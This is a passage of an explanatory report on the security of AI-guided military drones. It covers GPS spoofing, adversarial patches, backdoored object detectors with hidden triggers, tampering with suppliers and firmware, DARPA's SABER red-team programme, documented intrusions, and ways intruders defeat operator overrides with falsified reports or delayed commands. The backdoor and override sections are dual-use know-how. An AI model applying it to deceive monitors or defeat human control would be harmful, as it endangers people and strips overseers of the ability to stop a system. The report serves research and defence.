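The best-known demonstration of sensor deception on a drone took place in 2012. A satellite navigation receiver works out its position and speed from faint radio signals. Military signals are encrypted, but civilian signals were not at the time, so a transmitter could imitate them. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing that July, Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas compared the civilian signals to Monopoly money because they had a detailed structure but no built-in protection against counterfeiting.

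A month earlier, Humphreys's team had tested this at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, at the invitation of the Department of Homeland Security. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes the target as an unmodified Hornet Mini, a helicopter about five feet long and similar to the ones police forces used. It hovered about 60 feet above the ground while the team transmitted counterfeit signals from a hilltop 620 metres away. The false signals overpowered the real ones, and the receiver began to indicate that the helicopter was rising. The flight controller corrected for a climb that was not happening, so the helicopter dropped. According to Inside GNSS (2012), a safety pilot took over just before it would have hit the ground.

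The helicopter had an altimeter, and its software ignored the satellite reading of height. But the software used the satellite reading of vertical speed to predict where the helicopter would be a moment later, and falsifying that reading was enough to bring it down. A second sensor does not help much if the software blends that sensor's readings with false ones instead of comparing the two.

The team showed only short-term control. Shepard and colleagues wrote that crashing a drone with such equipment is not difficult, but steering it precisely is. The attacker must know the drone's true position to within metres at every moment and predict how its autopilot will respond. The drone industry's trade association told the House hearing that the test involved a low, hovering aircraft with minimal safeguards, and that the team had needed four years to develop the software. It added that since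 October 2006 the Department of Defense had required new unmanned aircraft to use encrypted satellite signals.

For those reasons the test is poor evidence about large American military drones. It applies better to cheap aircraft with civilian receivers, though not to those that navigate by terrain, like the Russian V2U.

### Patterns that mislead a camera

A neural network turns the numbers that make up a picture into scores, such as the likelihood that a certain area contains a vehicle. Someone with a copy of the network can calculate which changes to the picture would lower that score most, and combine them into a pattern. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial input. If the pattern can be printed and placed in the scene, they call it an adversarial patch. The pattern may look like meaningless blotches to a person.

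*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025), from the University of California, Irvine, describes an attack that uses a patterned umbrella against drones that follow a person at a fixed distance. The tracking software draws a box around the person in the camera picture, and the drone moves forwards or backwards to keep the box the same size. The umbrella's pattern makes the software draw a smaller box, which normally means that the person has moved away, so the drone flies closer.

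They tested three commercial drones, with ten flights each:

| Drone | Starting distance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 metres | Came within 9 metres, the range of a net gun, in 60% of flights, and within 6 metres in 30%. It never crashed. |
| DJI Neo | About 2 metres | Crashed in 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 metres | Crashed in 80% |

The researchers did not have the software inside these drones. They had designed each umbrella against a tracking model whose details they knew, and only one, whose pattern looked a little like a standing person, worked on the commercial drones. The failure of the others suggests that the pattern mattered, not just the presence of an umbrella. With only ten flights, though, six successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 26% and 88% at the 95% confidence level.

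Their results against known models were much stronger, but in those tests an experimenter carried the drone forward by hand, for safety, until the box had returned to its original size. From each of seven starting distances between 6 and 12 metres, the best patterns brought the drone to within half a metre. In tests on recorded video, the researchers also adjusted the patterns to evade software that detects implausible tracking. The adjustment reduced one detector's alarm rate from 60.7% of attacks to 2.8%.

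FlyTrap would matter most to a drone that is meant to keep its distance, such as one on reconnaissance. An attack drone that has locked on to a target is already meant to approach it, so drawing the drone closer would not protect the target. The target would have to make the tracking box shift to something else or disappear, which the umbrella tests did not measure.

In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) tried to hide three cars from an aerial detector by laying printed patterns on their roofs or on the ground around them. They filmed one site from about 40 metres up and another from a drone at about 60 metres. The detector was YOLOv3, an older model whose workings they knew in full.

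In digital tests, a pattern around the car worked best, cutting the detector's confidence that an object was present by 85.5%, compared with 72.6% for a pattern on the roof. Outdoors, the roof pattern worked better. At the lower site, confidence fell to between 20% and 34% of its normal level with the roof pattern, but only to 43% and 75% with the pattern around the car. Woo and Lee suggest that small errors in placement and changes of viewpoint make a pattern on the ground less effective, whereas one on the roof moves with the car.

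The outdoor figures are average confidence scores, so they do not show how often the detector would have missed a car. The outdoor tests also lacked a comparison with an ordinary printed sheet. In the digital tests, an unoptimised random pattern on the roof cut confidence by 29%, so some of the outdoor effect may have come simply from covering the roof.

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, designed roof decals limited to colours that a particular printer could reproduce. They tested these in simulation against thirteen model set-ups, each time comparing them with a decal of the same size that was not designed as an attack. Against the four object detectors, the designed decals succeeded in only 2.9% to 6.8% of cases, and the presence of a decal, whatever its design, accounted for between half and nine tenths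 of that effect.

Some models that label every pixel, instead of drawing boxes, were more vulnerable, but the camera's height still made a large difference. Seen from almost directly overhead, the decal defeated one of these models 69% of the time at 19 to 30 metres, but less than 4% of the time at 50 to 63 metres, where the camera can no longer resolve much of the pattern.

Shrestha and colleagues then took 24 pairs of photographs of two die-cast model vehicles, each pair showing a vehicle with and without a printed decal. They detected no effect and put the highest plausible success rate at 13.3%. That is above the 12.1% rate in simulation, so the test was too small to show that the simulation was wrong.

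Woo and Lee's result and this one are less contradictory than they look. Woo and Lee used real cars, a large sheet and a single old detector, and counted any fall in confidence as a success. Shrestha and colleagues counted a success only when the model no longer detected the vehicle. Together, the results suggest that printed patterns can weaken recognition from the air but can't yet be relied on to hide a vehicle.

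### Poisoned models and hidden triggers

Changing the model gives an attacker more choice about what goes wrong. One way to do this is data poisoning, which means adding false examples to the training data or altering existing ones. Crude poisoning makes the model perform worse, which its owner may notice in testing. A hidden trigger, also called a backdoor, is harder to find. The model learns to work normally on ordinary pictures but to give the attacker's chosen answer when a certain object or pattern appears, so tests without the trigger will not reveal anything unusual.

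Chan and colleagues demonstrated this for object detectors in 2022, according to *BadDet+* (2026). Their attacks could make a detector report an object that wasn't there, miss a real one, or mislabel one object or every object in the picture. For a weapon, these possibilities are more dangerous than those in the printed-pattern experiments, which tried to make a model miss a vehicle or draw too small a box around a person. Hiding a vehicle protects it from attack, but labelling a friendly truck as an enemy radar, as in the earlier example, redirects the weapon towards the truck.

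Most early triggers were marks that researchers added to image files. *CIS-BA* (2025) notes that such attacks require editing the image, which limits their use in the real world. *BadDet+* cites 2024 work by Doan and colleagues, which found that these synthetic triggers carry over poorly to physical objects such as traffic signs. Researchers have therefore turned to triggers that could plausibly appear in the scene, such as a basketball or an object rotated to a particular angle.

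*DETOUR* (2026) uses a mug as its trigger. The training method presents the mug in many positions, sizes and fields of view, so the camera does not have to see it in one exact place. The paper reports that attack effectiveness improved by 36.62% across six attack goals, with no loss of accuracy on normal pictures. Because this figure measures improvement, it does not show how often the mug would work in use.

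A mug would also be a poor trigger for a drone. In the aerial images for which Shrestha and colleagues designed their decals, one pixel covered about 5.6 centimetres of ground, so a mug would be roughly two pixels wide. A trigger visible from the air would have to be much larger, and the attacker would have to get it into the right place at the right time. Height and angle would cause many of the same problems as they do for a printed pattern. But unlike the maker of a patch, the attacker can use the model's training to make it respond to something easy to see.

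The attacker must still poison the model, which is harder when an army labels its own images on a closed network than when it downloads a public model and fine-tunes it. Even if the attacker succeeds, later training on clean data might weaken the trigger, and the attacker may have no chance to check whether it still works.

### Mission files, software and suppliers

An intruder who can reach the mission files could send an aircraft like Scaleout's to a different target by moving a boundary or raising the score of one vehicle type. This requires no understanding of neural networks, and every program on board would still run correctly. A false terrain map could similarly misdirect a drone that navigates by terrain.

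An intruder who alters mission data risks being caught, because people can read the data. An officer who compares the loaded target list with the written order could spot a change, but a moved boundary is easier to miss than a strange target type, and a hurried crew may check neither. Nobody can spot a change to a model's weights by reading them, because they may be millions of numbers with no individual meaning.

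Changing the onboard software gives an intruder more control. An altered ranking program could ignore the scores, while altered reporting software sends the operator a normal-looking status. An intruder might also disrupt the system without changing the AI's output. A question in DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) describes an attack that does this through a weakness in the code that receives the model's correct output. Testing the model by itself would not find that weakness. DARPA counts this as an attack on the AI if it has the intended effect on the mission.

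All these changes become more serious if the intruder makes them at a supplier or on a maintenance computer. An intruder at a supplier could use a trusted update to make the same change in every vehicle that receives it. Reinstalling the software may not help, because the replacement copy comes from the same source. Hackers have breached drone suppliers in wartime.

A maintenance computer reaches fewer vehicles, but it connects to them directly, even those with no radio link in flight. In Schneider's account, the Navy team that broke into the F-35's maintenance software did not show that it could have changed how the aircraft flew.

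### From the laboratory to the battlefield

Military systems often have several sensors, so an attacker would have to deceive each of them consistently. A pattern designed for a colour camera may have no effect on a thermal camera, and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, would still show a truck-shaped object if the pattern were printed on a truck's roof. This protection is strongest for large vehicles. In Bastian's plans for SABER, the ground vehicle has optical and thermal cameras, satellite navigation, lidar and radar, while the drone has an optical camera and perhaps a thermal one. The cheap drones that are most numerous at the front may have only a camera for aiming.

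An attacker also rarely knows the model. Xie and colleagues tested patterns designed for one tracker against other trackers. Their most effective type of pattern scored 53.6% on average against the models it was designed for, but 4.0% against others. A simpler, more human-looking type scored 33.9% and 13.1%. The score averages success over a range of thresholds, so it isn't the share of drones that an attacker would catch. One of the simpler patterns still worked on three commercial drones, so keeping the model secret helps but does not guarantee safety.

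A model may also not stay secret for long if the enemy regularly recovers the weapons that carry it. Recovering the model from an unencrypted computer, like the one Ukrainian investigators examined, would let the enemy design a pattern to fool it under laboratory conditions. The owner could respond by changing the model often, if it has new ones ready and can deliver them safely.

Movement weakens these patterns only slightly, at least over short distances. At the lower of Woo and Lee's two sites, the roof pattern reduced confidence to between 29% and 34% of normal on moving cars, and to between 20% and 29% on parked ones. Results varied more at the higher site, where all the cars were parked and confidence fell to between 21% and 75% of normal. Variety in vehicles and viewing positions is a bigger obstacle. When Shrestha and colleagues designed some patterns for a single picture, the model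 missed 47% of the vehicle's pixels outside the decal. That figure fell to 6.5% when one pattern had to work on many vehicles from many positions. A pattern that hides a truck in one picture may therefore work only in that picture.

The effect of distance is harder to judge because an attack drone flies straight at its target. It may recognise the target from hundreds of metres away, where a roof-sized pattern is a few pixels across. The pattern could begin to work in the last few dozen metres, when the drone has little time to turn. None of these experiments tested a drone in an attack dive.

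The success rate an adversary needs depends on the purpose. A printed pattern that saves one vehicle in ten might be worth using if it costs almost nothing, but the same rate would be useless to someone who wanted a particular drone to strike a particular building. Weak results for printed patterns are also poor evidence about altered files or software, which work at any height and against any number of sensors if the change comes after the sensors' data has been combined.

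### What SABER is testing

DARPA set up SABER because of this gap between the laboratory and the field. Researchers had mostly demonstrated attacks in conditions where they controlled the data and could see inside the AI, according to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025). The agency's programme page, *SABER*, describes the operational security risks of battlefield AI as "largely unknown". The 24-month programme is meant to build a red team, a group that plays the attacker, and to test it against autonomous vehicles that could enter service within one to three years.

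Bastian planned two nine-month exercises. In one, an unmanned ground vehicle has to cross difficult terrain, and the red team tries to reduce its average speed. In the other, a small rotary-wing drone flies reconnaissance and strike missions, and the red team tries to make them fail. The attackers may combine physical objects, adversarial inputs, hacking and electronic warfare, a combination that Bastian said no earlier work had used.

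The DARPA FAQ shows that SABER's design addresses most of the doubts about laboratory work. The red team must consider several sensors at once, its information about the target will range from full access to almost none, and the exercises will include poisoned data. Swarms are largely absent, since DARPA told applicants to assume that the vehicles operate independently. DARPA also said that SABER would assess weaknesses but not develop defences, although the red team would share its findings with the vehicles' owners.

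Bastian gave a formula for the red team's effectiveness:

R = 1 / (θ<sub>P</sub>P + θ<sub>T</sub>T + θ<sub>C</sub>C)

P is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, so a vehicle that normally averages 20 kilometres an hour and averages 10 under attack has a P of 0.5. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, each on a common scale, and the three θ values are weights that add up to one. The score rises when the attack does more damage, or when it is quicker or cheaper to produce. The target for the third of four experiments in each exercise is a score 20% above the starting level.

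This score measures the attackers more than the vehicle. If the weights are equal, T and C are both 0.6, and the attack has no effect, so that P is 1, the score is about 1.36. Halving the vehicle's performance raises the score by 29%, but halving the time and cost of the useless attack raises it by 38%. P would be more useful to an army deciding whether to trust a vehicle. For the drone exercise, the slides also list the mission failure rate as the numerator of P. Taken literally, that would lower the red team's score as more missions failed, so DARPA presumably means the success rate under attack.

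The public record so far consists of plans and contracts. SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026), a copy of an official notice, lists an award of about $3.9 million to BAE Systems dated 1 February 2026. In May, the American software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. Neither document gives results, nor does any of DARPA's public material on the programme.

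According to one question in the FAQ, the ground vehicle comes from RACER, DARPA's programme for off-road ground vehicles. In a recent exercise, four RACER vehicles searched a range at Fort Knox in Kentucky for simulated enemies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*. They moved and detected targets by themselves, but a person had to approve any shot. If an intruder had corrupted the detection software, the person approving shots would have been judging targets that the intruder had helped to choose.

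Outsiders may never learn how such vehicles perform under attack. Participants in the SABER exercises need a secret-level security clearance, and researchers need DARPA's approval before publishing anything.

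## What have real intrusions into military drones shown?

In most publicly known intrusions into military drones, the intruder reached a video link, support computers, an update server or company networks rather than the aircraft itself. Most of the drones involved also had remote pilots, so the cases are indirect evidence about onboard autonomy. They show which routes into a drone force have worked and how hard it can be to find out afterwards what happened.

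### Predator video, 2009

In December 2009 the Wall Street Journal reported that militants in Iraq had captured live video from American Predator drones using a $25.95 program called SkyGrabber. Officials told the newspaper that the militants had exploited an unprotected communications link in some of the aircraft, according to the excerpt in Small Wars Journal's *Insurgents hack U.S. drones* (2009). The Russian company SkySoftware had written the program to pick up music, video and other files that people download from the internet.

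AFP's *US fixed drones hacked by Iraqi insurgents* (2009) reports that a defence official confirmed the hacking and said the military had since fixed the problem. There was no evidence that the militants could control the drones or interfere with their flights, but they could see what the Americans were watching, which gave them a chance to move.

Accounts differ on when the military found out that militants were intercepting drone video. AFP gives July 2009, when troops found intercepted video on a captured militant's laptop, while IEEE Spectrum's *Iraqi Militants Tap Into UAV Video Feeds Using $25.95 COTS Software* dates the first such laptop to December 2008. American officials had known of the weakness since the 1990s but assumed that their adversaries could not exploit it. By 2009, adding encryption meant upgrading several components of a system that was already a decade old. Anyone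 who leaves the computer on a cheap autonomous drone unencrypted is making a similar assumption about the enemy.

### Malware at a drone base, 2011

In October 2011 the journalist Noah Shachtman reported in Wired that a virus had infected the ground stations at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, from which pilots flew American Predator and Reaper drones on missions over Afghanistan. The virus recorded the pilots' keystrokes but had not stopped them flying, according to the extract in MPR News' *A ghost in the drones* (2011).

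The Air Force disputed parts of this in an Air Force Space Command press release, *Malware Did Not Affect U.S. Air Force Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operations* (2011). It described the malware as a common program for stealing login details, not a keystroke recorder, and more of a nuisance than a threat. The infected computers belonged to a network that supported drone missions, and pilots flew the aircraft through a separate system.

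The two sides also disagree about who noticed the infection. Shachtman (2011) reported in *Get Hacked, Don't Tell* that officials at Creech kept it to themselves for two weeks, and that the 24th Air Force, which defends the Air Force's networks, learned of it from the press. The Air Force said the 24th detected the malware on 15 September and alerted Creech.

Nobody reported any loss of control. The most relevant detail for autonomous aircraft is how the malware spread. The Air Force found it on portable hard drives that it had approved for moving information between systems, so even a network with no outside connection became infected. The drives and laptops that load files onto a drone with no radio link could carry malware in the same way. The Creech malware seems to have been an ordinary program not aimed at drones, but malware written to target them could have used the same route.

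### Iran and the RQ-170, 2011

Two months later Iran displayed a nearly intact RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealth drone the CIA had been using for surveillance. This is the only case in which a state claims to have captured an aircraft by deceiving its onboard navigation.

The fullest version of the claim comes from an unnamed Iranian engineer in The Christian Science Monitor's *Exclusive: Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*. The engineer said that Iranian specialists jammed the drone's communications, which left it on autopilot, and then used spoofing to falsify its satellite position so that it landed in Iran as though it had reached its home base in Afghanistan. The engineer blamed damage to the drone's underside on a difference of a few metres in altitude between the two places.

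American officials consistently denied that Iran had brought the drone down. The Pentagon spokesman John Kirby said there was no sign of "hostile activity of any kind", Good Morning America reported. An unnamed official told the Associated Press that the drone had malfunctioned and that Iran "had nothing to do with it".

The CIA then spent ten weeks reviewing the loss. According to Fox News' *US data in Iranian hands after downed drone*, investigators thought one of the drone's three main data streams had sent bad information to its operator, who might have landed it by mistake. But they no longer had the aircraft and could not reproduce the fault. General Norton Schwartz, the head of the Air Force, later said the service knew the cause but would not release the details, according to SecurityWeek's *Air Force Says Iran Didn't Down Captured Drone*.

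Outside experts disagreed about whether Iran could have done it. Robert Densmore, a former US Navy electronic warfare specialist, told the Monitor that even military satellite navigation was very susceptible to manipulation. Ted Beneigh of Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University told the Associated Press that Iranian interference was "highly unlikely", because the drone would have used military signals with a classified code. Some engineers also argued that the RQ-170 steered mainly by inertial navigation, which calculates an aircraft's position from its own movements and needs no outside signal.

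A successful deception would explain why the drone was nearly intact, but so would its operator landing it by mistake. The engineer's account also requires much finer control than Humphreys's team showed over the helicopter at White Sands the following year. But the American explanation relies on a fault that nobody could reproduce and an unpublished cause, and the US government had an obvious reason to deny a hijacking. A malfunction seems somewhat more likely, but the public evidence is not conclusive.

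If the engineer was right, the drone's lost-link behaviour made the capture possible. Jamming cut off the operator, who might have noticed that the position was wrong, but it did not give Iran the controls. It left the aircraft relying on navigation signals that Iran could imitate.

### Russian update servers and drone makers, 2025

In the war in Ukraine, intruders have come closer to the drones' software. A volunteer group called Russian Hackers for the Front produces "1001", a modified version of the firmware (the built-in software) on Chinese-made DJI drones. It removes the manufacturer's limits on height, distance and location, hides the drone from some detectors, and lets it fly without satellite navigation. In July 2025 unidentified intruders broke into the servers that distribute the firmware, displayed a false message on the laptops used to install it, and shut the servers down, according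 to The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones*.

The breach was serious because the network was large. Shakirov's *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network* reports that more than 400 service centres were installing the firmware by August 2024. By the end of May 2025 the network claimed to have modified 250,000 drones, which implies about 560 a day that spring. These are the group's own figures, and the analyst Sam Bendett had called an earlier total unverifiable. After the attack, the group told its service centres to switch off their laptops, so the certain effect was a pause in preparing new drones, though there were still other ways to modify them.

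The developers said that the intruders had not altered the firmware. They first put the chance of a hidden backdoor as extremely low, then checked the firmware installed in the week before the attack and found no changes. This is somewhat reassuring, but the developers did the check themselves, and the intruders may have been inside for more than a week. The false message may be better evidence that the firmware was unaltered, because an intruder who had secretly changed it would have had good reason not to draw attention to the servers.

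The developers had restricted installation to approved service centres, apparently to keep the firmware away from civilians and Ukrainians. This restriction also made hundreds of centres dependent on one set of servers. If the intruders had replaced the firmware, their version might have disabled drones or revealed their positions. A similar update to an autonomous drone could also install a new AI model or target list.

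Nobody claimed responsibility. Shakirov thought Ukrainian military intelligence (HUR) was a reasonable guess, partly because it had claimed an attack on a similar Russian project in February 2024. Reports of the February attack differ considerably. Kyiv Post reported that HUR had breached Russian drone control programs and that the Russian military had lost access to its drones. According to Shakirov, users could not update their drone controllers, apparently because the attackers had flooded the servers with traffic. Flooding can block a server without giving the attacker access to it.

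Later in July 2025, two Ukrainian hacker groups claimed to have stolen and destroyed terabytes of data at Gaskar Group, a Russian drone manufacturer. HUR confirmed it had taken part and said the attack had paralysed the company's production software, according to The Record's *Ukraine-aligned hackers claim cyberattack on major Russian drone supplier* (2025). *Ukrainian hackers paralyze operations of major Russian drone manufacturer*, from Ukraine's state news agency Ukrinform, added that the attack had destroyed ten terabytes of backups and locked the factory doors, forcing staff to leave by the emergency exits. Gaskar acknowledged only "an attempted attack" and said it was working normally.

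The Record could not verify the claims. HUR's confirmation adds little, because HUR was one of the attackers. The hackers published samples of what they said was stolen data, including scans of employees' passports. If genuine, the samples support the claim of theft but not the claim that production stopped. The theft may matter more in the long run than any halt in production. HUR said that Ukraine's forces had received design documents and source code, which could help them look for weaknesses in drones already at the front.

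Ukraine has faced similar attacks. In 2025 its computer emergency team described hackers who posed as drone makers or state agencies and sent infected documents to soldiers and officials, according to Antoniuk's *Hackers are pretending to be drone companies and state agencies*. The malware stole passwords and other browser data. In January 2026 Ukrainian officials warned drone manufacturers that Russia was trying to steal technical documents and substitute software and firmware, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Countering cyber threats for drone manufacturers* (2026). The warning names no manufacturer whose firmware Russia had replaced, so it is stronger evidence of what Ukraine expects than of successful Russian attacks.

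### Reports of malware in Ukrainian drones

When jamming brings down a small attack drone without destroying it, the enemy can reprogram it and send it back. In April 2025 Forbes reported that Ukraine had begun putting malware in its drones to prevent this. *Ukraine's Trojan Horse Drones* (McNabb, 2025) summarises three versions. The simplest burns out the USB port of the computer or drone when someone connects them. Another blocks new firmware. The most advanced stays hidden until the drone is back in use, then reveals the Russian operator's position or takes over the drone.

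The evidence for these claims is thin. Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* traces the report to a video on social media and a Reddit post about it. dev.ua's *Russians complained that captured Ukrainian FPV drones contain computer viruses* attributes the story to pro-Ukrainian X users relaying complaints from Russian Telegram channels. None of these accounts includes a technical examination of an infected drone. The claim that the malware damages USB ports is easy to believe because doing so is fairly simple. Taking over a drone after the enemy has reprogrammed it would be much harder, since the new firmware might erase the malware, so that claim needs stronger evidence than social media posts.

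Even the simple version would create a problem for people who examine captured drones. They have to connect an unknown computer to their own equipment, which could give the drone's makers access to that equipment.

### What a captured drone gives away

Taking data from a captured drone is also an intrusion, and the best-documented kind in 2026. Ukrainian investigators read data from the computers of self-targeting Molniya drones, including the one that exploded in Zaporizhzhia in July. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, they had modules from intact test drones as well as burnt wreckage. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were its own, but the description of the software comes from the Ukrainian side.

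With onboard autonomy, the results of planning and training travel on the vehicle, and a captor could use them in several ways:

- With the AI model, an enemy could test camouflage and decoys as well as printed patterns.
- Stored maps and terrain images may indicate where the owner plans to fly. The V2U also carries such images, which its crew loads before take-off, according to Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*.
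- From the target library, meaning the types of object the drone should attack and any rules for ranking them, an enemy could learn what to hide and what to imitate.
- Cryptographic keys are secret numbers that encrypt messages or prove who sent them. If several vehicles share a key, capturing one might let an enemy read or forge messages to the others.

The Molniya case provides public evidence for the maps and target types. The accounts do not mention keys, and a drone with no radio might not need any for communication. They also do not say whether the investigators copied the AI model and ran it. Being able to do so would be more useful than having a list of the objects it recognises.

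Such knowledge could help with defences like those in Zaporizhzhia, where people have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. Tom's Hardware does not report whether the idea came from the recovered code or whether it works.

Information from a captured drone also goes out of date. The Kyiv Independent's *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones* (2026) describes a Defence Ministry institution that dismantles Russian weapons to find their weaknesses. Its researchers estimate that an effective countermeasure usually takes four to six months, while Russia can introduce further changes after two or three. Plastic sheeting, though, is presumably much quicker to arrange than a new jammer, and a leaked key could be useful the same day.

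Investigators can also learn a lot from a drone's hardware without its software. HUR identified an Nvidia computer on a Chinese circuit board in a recovered V2U, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). Tom's Hardware reports that Ukrainians have now linked the same family of computers to four Russian weapons. This gives investigators some idea of what each weapon can run and where its parts come from, though the weapons may run different software.

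How much an enemy gains depends partly on how well the owner protects the data. In the spring of 2026 Russian forces captured and dismantled a Hornet, an American-made attack drone that Ukraine uses as far as 150 kilometres behind the front. Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics* reports that Russia learned how the hardware works but did not obtain the software that makes the drone effective. The article does not explain what kept Russia from obtaining the software. If the claim is right, the makers must have encrypted the software, erased it or run the important parts elsewhere, because any software that guides the drone in flight must be on board in some form. Encryption also needs anti-tamper measures to stop a captor from extracting the key.

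The RQ-170 had more protection than the Molniya. According to Fox News, it was supposed to delete the intelligence it had gathered if it malfunctioned, though the fault that brought it down may have prevented this. Officials thought that encryption would protect whatever remained. Iran later claimed to have decoded all of it, but offered no proof that outsiders could check. Iran also built drones of a similar shape, which encryption could not prevent. In 2018 Israel shot down one that Israeli media described as largely copied from the RQ-170.

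### Has an intruder redirected an autonomous weapon?

None of these accounts describes an intruder taking over an autonomous weapon's choice of target. The RQ-170 case is the closest to a takeover in flight, if Iran's claim is true, but the RQ-170 was a surveillance aircraft and the claim concerns its navigation. The intruders in the "1001" servers might have been able to alter thousands of drones, but these were remotely piloted and there is no evidence that the intruders did so.

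This absence is limited evidence, because victims rarely volunteer such information. The US military knew about the intercepted Predator video for months before a newspaper reported it. The Air Force released details of the Creech malware only after Shachtman's story, and said its usual policy was not to discuss the status of its forces. The Record called the Russian developers' admission about their servers rare.

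Attackers have their own reasons to keep some attacks secret. HUR can publicise an attack that wipes a company's servers, because the company already knows about it. But an agency that had found a way to redirect enemy drones would lose that ability by disclosing it, because the enemy would replace the software. The public record therefore probably overrepresents sabotage relative to covert tampering.

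A successful attack might also look like a fault. The RQ-170 had an operator and several data streams, but after a ten-week inquiry investigators still could not reproduce what went wrong. An attack drone that sends no reports and explodes on impact leaves them much less to examine. Nothing suggests that anyone tampered with the drone that hit a building in Zaporizhzhia, but an altered terrain map could have had the same result.

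Intruders have also had few targets for this kind of attack. The V2U has been in combat only since February 2025, and Russia is thought to have begun AI-guided test flights of the Molniya in May 2026. Intruders have had little time to study these weapons, and many of the drones destroy themselves on their first flight.

The lack of public reports of intruders redirecting autonomous weapons may mean little. Suppose this had happened ten times, and each case independently had a one in ten chance of becoming public. The probability that none became public would be 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%. If each case had an even chance of becoming public, that probability would be about 0.1%. These numbers are invented, but they show that the result depends heavily on how likely such cases are to become public.

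For large attacks, that chance is probably high. Russian soldiers' complaints about damaged USB ports reached the international press within weeks or months, and Russian military channels have openly discussed their losses to the Hornet. If dozens of drones attacked the troops who launched them, someone would probably post a video. But if a single drone hit the wrong truck, people might assume it was an ordinary mistake.

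## How can operators lose the ability to override?

An override is an authorised person's ability to stop, change or take over what a system is doing. Suppose an intruder has altered the target list on the small armed aircraft from the earlier example, and the aircraft is flying towards a friendly truck. A supervisor at the control station has a radio link and an "abort" button. To save the truck, the supervisor has to see that something is wrong, understand it, decide to step in and send the command. The aircraft then has to receive the command, accept it as genuine and turn away in time.

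| Step | Effect of a cut link | What an intruder might do |
|---|---|---|
| See the problem | Video and status reports stop | Send reports that look normal |
| Understand it | The operator has only the last report to go on | Make the attack look like an ordinary fault |
| Decide to act | The operator has to guess whether contact will return | Strike when the operator is busiest |
| Send the command | The station transmits to nobody | Disable the control station |
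| Receive it | Nothing arrives | Block or delay the message |
| Accept it | No command to check | Make the vehicle reject its real operator |
| Obey in time | The vehicle follows its lost-link behaviour | Make the vehicle acknowledge the command and carry on |

If each step worked 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole override would work only about 70% of the time (0.95<sup>7</sup>). But the steps are not independent, because a single jammer can stop both the reports and the command, and a single change to the onboard software can falsify the status and disable the abort.

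### Reports that hide the problem

A remote operator usually knows a vehicle's condition and surroundings only from the data it sends back. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026), a survey of research on remotely operated four-legged robots, describes several ways to falsify that data. An intruder could replay recorded video, so that the operator sees a quiet scene while the robot does something else. False battery or temperature warnings could make the operator withdraw a robot that is working properly.

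Engineers can check for replayed signals by predicting what the sensors should report and raising an alarm when the readings differ from the predictions by more than noise would explain. According to Sabouri, standard tests of this kind catch only 35% to 75% of replays at a 5% false-alarm rate. If the software ran such a test once a second, it would raise about three false alarms a minute, and an operator would soon stop looking at them.

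Some false data can pass the test. Sabouri describes work by Kwon and Ueda, who set out mathematical conditions under which an attacker can change how a remote machine moves without leaving any detectable trace in the signals. They confirmed this was feasible over a link between the United States and Japan. They studied robot arms, and a drone flying in gusty wind would probably be harder for an attacker to predict. A view from outside the vehicle, such as another drone's camera or a radar, would help because the attacker would have to falsify that too.

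Operators can also misread accurate reports. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, the ship's Aegis combat system supplied accurate altitude data, but the crew reported that the aircraft was descending when it was climbing. The display had no indicator of whether altitude was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper, during combat. An engineer at the contractor had argued for such an indicator in the 1970s.

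Another possible explanation for the crew's mistake is that the system moved the airliner's track number, without alerting anyone, to an American aircraft landing on a carrier. In either case, the information was somewhere in the system, and the crew had about four minutes to find it.

### Commands that arrive too late

An aircraft flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the last kilometre to a truck in 36 seconds. If its supervisor needs 15 seconds to notice that it is on the wrong course, 10 to understand why and 5 to decide and press the button, six seconds remain for the command to arrive and the aircraft to turn. Ten seconds of interference would be enough to block the override, even if the link then recovered. These timings are invented, but the available time is often short, and people use most of it noticing the problem and deciding what to do.

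Delay interferes more with taking over the controls than with sending an abort. Sabouri reports that delays above 200 milliseconds substantially hinder remote operators and those above 500 milliseconds make precise manipulation unfeasible. An intruder who adds half a second of delay could therefore leave the operator able to abort but with no practical way to steer.

Checking who sent the command takes the vehicle little time by comparison. Setting up an encrypted connection adds roughly 100 to 150 milliseconds, and resuming an earlier one can take less than 10 milliseconds. The problem is more serious if the intruder has changed the keys on the vehicle, because it would then reject its owner's commands.

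Obeying a stop command can also cause harm. A wheeled robot can usually brake and stand still, but a four-legged robot that cuts power to its legs on a staircase will fall. Sabouri cites research in which uncontrolled falls produced impact speeds about three times those of a controlled descent. An aircraft that cuts its motor also falls, and a boat that stops in a shipping lane may cause a collision. The designer has to decide in advance what "stop" means for each vehicle, and perhaps for each stage of its mission.

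### What the vehicle does when the link fails

A vehicle that loses contact falls back on its lost-link behaviour. Anyone who can jam the link can trigger that behaviour, so an adversary who knows what it is can plan for it.

| Lost-link behaviour | What it protects | What an adversary may gain by provoking it |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | The vehicle | An abandoned mission, and perhaps the location of the launch site |
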